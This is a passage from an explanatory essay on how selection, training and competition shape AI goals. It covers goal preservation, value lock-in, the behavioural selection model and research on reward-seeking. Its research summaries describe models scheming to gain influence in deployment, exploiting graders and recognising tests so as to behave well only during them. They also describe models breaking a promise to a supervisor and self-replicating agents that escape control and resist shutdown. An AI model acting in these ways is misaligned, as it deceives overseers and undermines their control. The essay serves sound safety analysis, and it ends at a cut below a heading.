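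The planners in Christiano's argument are patient and judge the far future by their current values, so they have the reason Omohundro described to preserve their goals. Competition may also make such agents more common. An agent that can satisfy itself by rewriting its values has little reason to save for period 500, so it would fall behind one that can't. Selection would then favour agents that have long-range values and protect them, whether those values concern art or music.

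It may also be possible to give an agent long-range goals that it does not defend. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines goals that lead an agent to accept updates to them without giving it a reason to seek those updates. A goal is *recursively corrigible* only if any successors it gives the agent a reason to create also accept updates to their goals. An agent with such a goal would pass on its openness to correction along with its other aims.

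### When an agent would change its own values

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, including when others can see those goals. An art lover may lose a profitable deal because its partner expects it to break its word as soon as that would pay for another gallery. It could solve this by making itself value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting the partner inspect the change. It would then get more art than if it had kept its original values, but its successors would inherit promise-keeping as a second terminal value. The commitment machines in the fighting game served a similar purpose without changing what any agent wanted.

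The art lover might also change its values to please or frustrate other agents who care what it wants. Or it may have goals about its own goals, like a person who wants to become compassionate and not just act that way. An agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision. For example, an art lover might discard its detailed preferences about how to light a gallery near a kind of star it never expects to visit.

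Except for goals about goals, these changes serve the values the agent already has, so they don't refute the argument for goal preservation. But they show that an agent can reason perfectly and still leave successors whose values differ from its own. If each generation makes a small change that it considers worthwhile, the changes could add up to one the original art lover might not have approved of.

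Another difficulty is that most agents have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises this objection to the claim that agents will generally try to stay alive, since survival may help with one goal without helping with the agent's goals as a whole. The objection also applies to guarding a value. An agent that loves art but also prizes privacy may not want to search every successor's mind for signs of disloyalty.

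An agent can also lose more by guarding its values than by letting them drift. Suppose an agent that loves art starts a line of successors, and one successor in 10,000 stops loving art in each generation. After 1,000 generations, about 90 per cent of the line still loves art. If inspections could prevent every error but used 0.1 per cent of the line's resources in each generation, the whole line would love art, but it would be only 37 per cent as large as without inspections, and there would be less than half as much art. Inspections would be worthwhile if they used only one millionth of the line's resources in each generation, because the line would then be only about 0.1 per cent smaller.

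Copying errors slow the spread of a type, just as slower reproduction does. A value that agents copy accurately therefore spreads faster than one they copy less accurately, even if the agents holding each value reproduce equally fast.

### Copying people and copying programs

Human parents have few ways to guard their values. Nettle points out that the machinery that copies DNA makes a physical copy of the molecule, whatever it codes for. A child picks up beliefs and tastes without any physical copying, by seeing what a parent does, guessing at the reasons, and later doing something similar for its own purposes. The child's memory, attention and existing opinions all affect the result, and they tend to push it in consistent directions. Repeating the lesson more often may not help, because repetition doesn't remove a bias in how children interpret it.

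Bostrom suggests that humans often let their values change because they don't know precisely what those values are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond self-knowledge. In organisms, the processes that distinguish good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different situations, so no single utility function could replace them. If that is right, nobody could give a machine human values by writing them in a file.

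A program can nevertheless copy a mind without understanding it, as a photocopier can reproduce a page in any language. Shulman expects substantive errors to be many orders of magnitude rarer in digital copies than in biological ones, because computers can compare several copies and repair any that disagree. One simple method is to store an odd number of copies and take a majority vote on every bit. Suppose each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks, and the description of an agent's values is a billion bits long.

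| Copies compared | Expected wrong bits after one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 |
| 7 | 0.00000000000004 |

With seven copies, the chance of any wrong bit after a trillion checks is only about 3 or 4 per cent. Real error-correcting codes achieve this accuracy with much less storage. An agent that used them would be like the near-perfect copiers, whose neutral values barely change.

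The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A fire may destroy all the copies in one building, which is a reason to keep them far apart. Distance helps less against a flaw in the checking software, or against an intruder who alters every copy at once. Majority voting also can't detect an error that was there from the start, so if the art lover made a mistake when it first described its values, its successors will preserve that mistake too.

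An agent's behaviour can also change even if the file that stores its values does not. Error correction works best if a mind keeps its values separate from what it learns, so that it can learn without changing them. If its values are spread through the same connections as its knowledge, as they seem to be in human brains, learning may change them. Such an agent could regularly restore a saved copy of itself, but it would lose what it had learned since the copy was made.

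### When the world turns out to be different

An agent can also keep the exact wording of its goal but no longer know what the words refer to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists, and its goal may be defined in terms of things in that model. De Blanc imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to decide what its goal means before it can make plans.

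De Blanc tried to find a systematic method for such translations and tested it on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The method matches new places to old ones so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. The match has to predict both what the agent will see and where each move will take it. A computer search matched the two ends of the new corridor almost perfectly with the two ends of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

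The match is less clear for the places between the ends. The search matched the middle place of the new corridor about half to the second place of the old corridor and half to the third. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the old corridor's four places. De Blanc's match would send it to the fourth of the new corridor's five, which is also next to the right-hand end. But it would also be reasonable to send it to the third place, counting from the left. Two successors with identical copies of the goal could settle on different answers and pass them on, and comparing the stored bits would not reveal an error.

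De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. Defining a goal entirely by what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, since that part of its model doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about what an agent does to the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate its own perceptions instead of changing the world. Bostrom mentions that an agent might also rewrite its goals in order to preserve them, by translating them into a new ontology.

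How much this matters depends on the goal and on when the agent has to act on it. An agent that puts off translating its goal, as the paperclip maker could, avoids falling behind, but its values may still change because it may have revised its understanding of physics many times by then. Resources are useful under almost any interpretation of the goal, so agents with rival interpretations would grow equally fast, and selection would not favour the interpretation closest to what the founders meant.

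### Lock-in

A lock-in can halt competition over values only if it keeps both terms of the Price equation, selection and transmission, close to zero. Accurate copying controls the transmission term, but selection can still act if a rival with different values can grow faster.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, analyse whether this would be feasible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Such AI could store complex values digitally and apply them to unforeseen situations. A written constitution can't do this, because its meaning depends on judges who die and are replaced by others with different views. Error correction would protect the stored values from small faults, and copies in distant places would protect them from local disasters. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that institutions could easily become so stable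 that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it might last for millions of years or longer.

Human institutions have achieved something similar on a much smaller scale. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 through surveillance, force and control of what people are taught. But its rulers die, and each succession gave the regime a chance to change course. An institution run by copies of one program would have no successions.

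Later researchers agreed that digital systems could preserve values in this way, but they were considering entities of roughly human ability and expected some of the safeguards to fail with a superintelligence. Changes caused by thinking are also harder to prevent than changes caused by damage. An institution could try to forbid any reasoning that might alter its values, but this would halt progress in philosophy. One critic doubted that an institution could halt philosophy without also halting technology, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions about it. An institution that stopped learning might be unable to deal with a new danger, a concern similar to Hanson's fear that a civilisation will decay if it halts its evolution.

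It could compromise by keeping an original copy of its founders' minds switched off and waking a fresh duplicate whenever a hard question arose. The duplicate would have exactly the founders' values, but would first need to learn enough about the changed world to understand the question. If the founders had loved art, whether the duplicate counted some new activity as art might depend on what it read first.

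## How goals given by design and training differ from evolved ones

Accurate copying preserves whatever values a machine starts with, including values its builders did not want. Founders who want an institution to love art for a million years must first build a machine that loves art. A *designed goal* is one that people intend an artificial system to have, whether or not the system ends up with it. Animals have no designed goals, because nobody intended them to want food or sex.

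### Writing a goal and training for one

A programmer can write some goals directly. A simple chess program contains a formula for scoring positions, which might give nine points for a queen and five for a rook, and it searches for moves that lead to high scores. The formula may be a poor one, but anyone can open the file, see what the program maximises and change it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain no such formula. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, which developers set by training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person,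 an ordinary program or another model.

The score, or *reward*, often comes from a rule that people can read. But the rule is part of the training program, and the finished model runs without it. The model's goals then depend on how training changed its weights, much as people's liking for sugar depends on their genes and not on whether sugar still helps them have children.

### Evolution and training compared

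| | Evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Developers, who can change it |
| What varies | Individuals in a population | The responses of one model |
| What carries over | Genes, and among humans also culture | Adjusted weights; from one model to the next, also data and methods |
| Information from each trial | Whether an animal lived and bred | A score or a complete example answer |
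| Need to reproduce | Yes | No |

Developers can choose what to reward, but they often can't measure what they care about. They may want code that works well for years and instead reward code that passes today's tests.

Mutations arise regardless of what an animal needs, so evolution requires many individuals and many deaths. Training can use a single model because a program can calculate, for each weight, which small change would make a rewarded response more likely. But the model has to try a response before a grader can reward it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration therefore determines which motivations are ever evaluated.

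Within one training run, each version of a model inherits the weights of the version before it. When developers build a new model from scratch, it may inherit only their recipe, meaning the data, the code and the training methods. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats recipes as what selection acts on, and one of a recipe's traits is how strongly later training adds new kinds of task. The paper notes that selection for better recipes can go wrong if those tasks teach a model to exploit its grader.

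Training can also supply far more information per trial than natural selection can. An animal's survival or death is a single yes or no about everything it inherited, and luck often decides it. A pass-or-fail test of a model likewise provides at most one bit. But if developers provide an ideal 500-word answer, and the model would have given each word a one in four chance, the answer contains 500 × log₂4 = 1,000 bits that the model lacked. Developers can also describe the character they want in plain language and train the model on the description, which has no parallel in evolution.

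Much of this information may have no bearing on the model's goal. If a model that cared about honesty and a model that cared about praise would both write the same 500 words, none of the 1,000 bits would help tell them apart.

Finally, a model does not have to reproduce to do well in training. Developers copy it when they are satisfied with it, whether or not it tends to copy itself. Training on mathematics problems therefore does not directly favour a desire for descendants, whereas Hanson expects natural selection eventually to favour one.

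### Different goals with the same score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the case of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, both goals earned the same reward. The paper also mentions a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

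Let *b*(*g*, *s*) be what a system with goal *g* does in situation *s*, and let *R* be the reward for doing it. The expected reward for having goal *g* is

Σ P(*s*) × *R*(*s*, *b*(*g*, *s*)), summed over all training situations *s*.

A trained agent's goal affects its reward only through its behaviour, just as a planner's values affect its fitness only through its plans. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation therefore get the same reward, even if they would lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere.

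In a population of animals, random drift would change how common two such goals were as some animals died and others replaced them. A training run normally involves one model and no deaths. Two runs can still end differently by chance, because developers start with random weights and the model samples its responses at random. But the outcome also depends heavily on what the model was like at the start, the order in which it learned things, and how easy each goal is to learn.

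The effect of the starting point is clearest when developers penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, as they often do. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible probability for a response *y* is

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *p*₀(*y*) is its probability at the start, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the replicator equation, with e^(*r*/β) in place of the growth factor. If β is 0.5, a response with a reward of 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to one with a reward of 0. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they started with.

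Suppose a model starts 10 per cent of tasks by reasoning about what the user wants, 2 per cent by reasoning about what the grader will reward, and the rest by guessing. Guessing always fails, and the other two approaches always succeed. Under the formula, the model remains five times as likely to reason about the user as about the grader, however rare guessing becomes.

Without the penalty, the ratio can grow. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a more common line of thought appears in more attempts, so training strengthens it more. In this example, by the time about 93 per cent of attempts succeed, the model is 41 times as likely to think about the user as about the grader. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation resembling the replicator equation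 for how a model's responses compete during training on tasks with checkable answers.

The order of events in training matters too. If a grader catches and penalises a model's first crude attempts to cheat, the model may stop trying and never discover a subtler method that would have earned more reward. A model that found the subtler method first might come to rely on it.

Some goals are also easier to learn because they concern features that stand out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over to the new environments. This helps explain goals like the coin agent's, if "right" is easier to pick out than "coin".

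### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these ideas in a method for predicting what goals trained systems will have. It applies selection to *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish it detects in front of it. The pattern has influence to the extent that the robot would act differently without it. If reaching for rubbish earns rewards, training increases that influence.

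A *motivation* is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. The result can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket in a line of code. The term helps predict behaviour, and does not imply that a model has a separate part that works like a human desire.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects to estimate how strongly training favours a motivation. In their example, a model writes code and is rewarded for passing tests and for a good rating from another model. High reward gives the pattern that produced it more influence over the model's behaviour in *deployment*, when people use the model. That influence has further effects, such as more power for the model or more paperclips in the world. Any motivation that reliably leads to high reward in training will therefore gain influence in deployment, wherever its goal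 appears on the graph.

Three kinds of motivation can do this equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it.
- *Schemers* want something that influence in deployment could bring about, so they comply with training as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as wanting to pass tests when coding and wanting to please people in conversation.

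A schemer differs from a fitness-seeker much as the art lover differs from the copy maker.

The motivation that developers intended may do worse than all of these. Suppose 3 per cent of the coding tests used in training are faulty and accept only wrong answers. A model that cares about correct code will fail those tests, while a model that cares about passing tests can get full marks. More training on the same tests will then favour the goal of passing tests. Changing the tests can remove this advantage, but it can't rule out other goals that match the intended one on every test.

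Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both new evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Fitness serves as the evidence, and the prior plausibility comes from what they call implicit priors, which include everything a model learned in pretraining. Anthropic's persona selection model, one account of this starting point, treats a language model as an author that can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this account, a character familiar from pretraining would be easier to reinforce than one the model has to learn from scratch.

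A single general aim may need fewer weights than a kludge of many habits, which would make training more likely to produce it. But habits have the advantage of working faster than reasoning about a distant aim. Counting possible goals doesn't show that scheming is likely without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, as one reader pointed out. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, but a million possible goals may together be less likely than a single one that is easy to learn.

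An instrumental strategy can also turn into a terminal value. If a model pursues reward only as a means to its original goal, and training never includes a case where the two require different actions, the model never uses the parts that connect reward to that goal. Those parts may weaken until only the pursuit of reward is left. Goal preservation could counteract this if the model detected the change and could resist it.

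### Varied training and general motives

Kludges of learned habits work well on familiar tasks but fail when a task needs a habit the model hasn't learned, so each new kind of task tends to strengthen motives that work everywhere. But if developers calculate reward in only a few ways, one narrow motivation for each may be enough.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which some reasoning aims at reward and other behaviour earns reward without considering it. In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed plotted against the initial rarity is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so if reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, multiplying the diversity by a roughly fixed factor makes up for it.

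A simpler calculation shows why variety in training tasks favors a general motive. Suppose a model has a habit for each kind of task and a general motive of finding out what the grader wants, which starts with a thousandth of the strength of each habit. Training produces 1,000 successes, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each success multiplies the strength of the general motive and the relevant habit by 1.01. With one kind of task, the ratio of the general motive to the habit stays at 1 to 1,000. With two kinds, each habit is reinforced only 500 times, and the ratio ends at about 1 to 7. With ten kinds, the general motive ends up nearly eight times as strong as each habit. The calculation ignores the weakening of reinforcement once success is common.

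In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a way to measure such pressures. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how features of training make a trait more or less common. They verified it on a range of training methods and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

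Measuring the pressures matters because a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. If a model is more careful whenever it thinks about its grader, and care produces better answers, then thinking about the grader will spread along with care, just as Sober's toy selected green balls because they were small. Developers who penalised every mention of the grader might only teach the model not to mention it. They would do better to find a way to reward careful responses that show no interest in the grader.

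Developers also test models before deployment and retrain those that behave badly. They can run an *honest test*, which truthfully offers high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose goal is reward will accept, even though developers may then retrain it, while one whose goal is influence in deployment will refuse because it could lose that influence by accepting. Passing an honest test therefore does not show that a model has the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who focus only on reward overlook similar motivations that are at least as plausible. If developers repeatedly train a model on the tests it fails, it may also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them.

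### When models acquire the values they express

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how models' opinions change during training. At many points during the training of four models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, they asked 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

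Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers and tended to stay neutral. Training on one model's answers can thus give another model the same opinion, even if the two share no weights.

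The researchers next trained models on pairs of answers in which people or other models had marked one answer as better. This stage, called preference optimisation, usually did little to change the models' values, but supportive answers on climate change rose by 1, 20 or 27 percentage points, depending on the method. The better and worse answers in ordinary datasets mostly express similar values, so training on them does little to favour one value over another. When the researchers made pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation could change the values the model expressed.

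The early stage of training therefore matters partly because later stages happen not to test the same opinions, much as a selectively neutral trait can persist because selection does not act on it. But an opinion about immigration in a short answer may not be a terminal value, or predict what the model would do if it had real choices to make.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general structure in models' preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They varied the order of the options and repeated the questions, then tried to assign each outcome a utility that would predict the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers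 *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

They also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. If a model assigns a promotion a utility of 10 and no promotion a utility of 0, and hard work raises the chance of promotion from 20 to 60 per cent, then working hard should have a utility 4 higher than not working hard. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did. This is evidence that models' stated preferences have an instrumental structure, but a model that had learned how people rank such outcomes could show the same structure without pursuing any of them.

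### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to distinguish between goals that score equally well in ordinary training. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes a grader will reward. In one case, they asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

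Such reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, and a capable model may distrust claims it reads in a request. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of a model learned that graders rewarded a compact way of writing Python code, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

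(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model with only a general preference for comprehensions would use them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. The researchers made similar comparisons between graders and users, and used an invented European law as another control.

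They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions, while the gaps between other authorities stayed closer to zero. Honesty changed similarly. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then couldn't complete its task without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

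To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to flatter. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less.

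These results show that training can strengthen a motive that its designers did not intend, but they do not show whether the motive is terminal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo might differ from o3 in this respect because of its starting point or its training tasks, but the comparison does not isolate either.

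### Whether human evolution is a fair guide to training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made human evolution central to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. For example, they discuss the taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. In their view, nobody who knew only that selection favours leaving descendants could have predicted this. They expect training to be similarly unreliable, so an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting something strange that only happened to go with helpfulness in training.

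The AI researcher Quintin Pope made one of the strongest cases against the analogy between evolution and AI training in essays from 2022 and 2023. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns most of its specific values during a lifetime. Training acts directly on the weights that store whatever values a model has, so human learning is a closer comparison. Modern people who love ice cream do so because they grew up with it and found it rewarding, not because an ancient hunter's values failed in a new environment. On this view, the main lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for behavior they don't want.

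Pope's distinction is a good reason not to use the history of one species to estimate how often training will fail. It does not solve the problem that different goals can earn equal scores. The coin agent learned directly from rewards, and its developers rewarded exactly the behaviour they wanted, since running right led to the coin. They could have avoided the error by moving the coin around, but they would have had to think beforehand of the difference between reaching the coin and running right. Developers can at least run such tests before deployment, whereas natural selection could not adapt people to contraception before anyone invented it.

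The analogy can also support a milder forecast. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that selection made people care a great deal about food, but satisfying hunger is now fairly cheap. It suggests that an AI's unintended desires could likewise be manageable if developers satisfied them, rather than leaving the AI to satisfy them by escaping control. This would not work for a desire that grows with every new resource, like the copy maker's.

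*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepts part of each side's case. To show why motives matter, it points to differences in people's desire for status or children. Selection favoured these desires long ago, and they lead to very different lives today. But the paper also attributes much of human motivation to culture, and says reflection may turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. Culture or reflection could change a model's values after its developers had chosen them well.

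Language models can also understand more about the process that shapes them than early animals could. Samuelson and Swinkels attributed proxy desires to animals' ignorance of what leads to descendants. A language model has read about training and can often reason accurately about its grader, so it could come to value reward itself, whereas no early animal could have valued fitness. Its unintended goal might then be the training criterion rather than a collection of appetites like an animal's.

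## Whether artificial agents undergo Darwinian selection

Training changes the weights of one model, but people also choose between finished models. Natural selection might act on AI systems through these choices, because people copy some models widely, imitate others and stop using the rest. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will, and that competition between developers will favour selfish systems.

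Artificial agents, like wolves, undergo Darwinian selection for a trait if they vary in it, pass it on, and leave more or fewer descendants at least partly because of it. The last condition excludes traits like color in Elliott Sober's sorting toy, where the green balls reach the bottom only because they are the smallest.

### What counts as offspring

An AI system can leave descendants in several ways.

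| Offspring | What they inherit | Who decides how many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies of a model | All its weights | The developer and paying users |
| Modified versions of a model with public weights | Most of its weights | Anyone with suitable computers |
| The developer's next model | Data, code and training methods | The developer |
| A rival's imitation | Some design ideas or behaviour | The rival |

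Selection among running copies of one model can change little, because the copies are almost identical. Suppose a company runs a million copies and shuts down the half that did worst. The remaining copies have the same weights as the ones it shut down, so every disposition that training produced is as common as before. Only things that differed between copies can become more common, such as the notes that one agent leaves for the next.

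Models vary in their dispositions, and people prefer some to others. A developer's next model may take only its training recipe from the last, but Hendrycks argues that resemblance between the two is enough to count as inheritance, just as people pass on ideas without copying them exactly.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these minimal conditions, but they point out that some populations are much more Darwinian than others. Animals inherit their genes mostly from their parents, while companies borrow improvements from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Borrowing mixes the lines of descent. It can also separate a useful feature from a value that happened to occur with it, because a rival can copy the feature alone, although copying a whole set of weights transfers both.

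There are also far fewer competing models than running copies. Suppose 20 lines of models compete under the simple copying rule used to calculate the chances of a takeover among settlers. A line with a one per cent advantage has about a 5.5 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a line with no advantage. A line that people are twice as likely to copy has a 50 per cent chance. Selection between models can therefore act on large differences in commercial appeal, but when the differences are small, the outcome will depend mostly on chance.

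### Competition and selfish systems

Hendrycks expects companies to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because those that refuse will lose business to those that don't. Companies will also give their agents different limits. One may tell its agent not to break the law, and another may tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also profit from a crime. If it usually earns more, other companies will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a firm's daily work depends on it, will also last longer.

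Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense without having a concept of humans. So can an agent that values art and seizes territory now to fill it with galleries later. The argument is therefore a much better guide to how successful systems will behave than to what they will want for its own sake.

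Hendrycks says that an AI obsessed with paperclips would not be very fit among rivals without that obsession. As with the paperclip makers that Berglas imagined, this is true only if the AI makes paperclips during the competition.

The historical evidence is mixed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later replaced such programs with systems that learn from data, which perform better but are much harder to understand. Hendrycks takes this as a sign that competition erodes safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because a bad record can lose them passengers.

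The airline comparison shows that competition can reward safety when customers and regulators can see the danger. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI's unwanted aim may have no visible effect for years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has a much wider range of uses, but they don't think either difference would lead people to select for selfishness.

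### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Dogs meet all the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce unequally, but the result is the opposite of selfishness. AI systems are in a similar position as long as people decide which ones to develop and release. For example, GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

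Critics accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His premises cover any process that meets the minimal conditions for selection, including dog breeding, but his conclusion depends on selection being unguided. This is a strong objection to the step from "AI systems undergo selection" to "AI systems will become selfish".

Hendrycks had given a reason for ignoring the distinction. Competition constrains developers, so even one that controls a risky system's reproduction may release it only because rivals would otherwise get ahead. What selection produces then depends on what developers and customers reward under that pressure, which may include some selfish behaviour. Boudry and Friederich also accept that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

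A selfish system might also pretend to be docile so that people keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. Their reply is fair if selection by users is the only source of selfishness, but training can give a model unintended motives before any user sees it. A model that hid them well could survive many rounds of selection.

### Who controls copying, and for how long

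Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve to resist being switched off if they escaped from domestication ("went feral") and, over many generations, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. They disagree about whether market competition already has this effect while people still control the copying, and about how long people will keep that control.

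In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry that AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many people can copy and modify the model cheaply, and some will want it to evade filters or attack computers.

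Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Medieval dog breeds arose without a central programme, and varied tastes make it less likely that every lineage will end up with the same bad trait. Similarly, Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce successors in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, and parasites have evolved among them without anyone selecting for parasitism.

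Müller and colleagues also object that breeders of cattle or maize don't select for traits that make their stock harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to other computers can act against its operators' wishes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a summer 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Such an intrusion could help an agent reproduce without human control, though it is not itself reproduction.

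Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be central and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". They argue that partial control could make matters worse, because an imperfect attempt to delete feral AI systems would favour those best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

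Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems hunting feral ones. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible damage is irreversible.

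AI systems could also take over reproduction without starting a blind struggle for survival. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their successors. The successors' goals would then depend mainly on their designers' goals and how accurately the designers could copy them, as in the earlier cases of goal preservation.

### Copies that share the same fate

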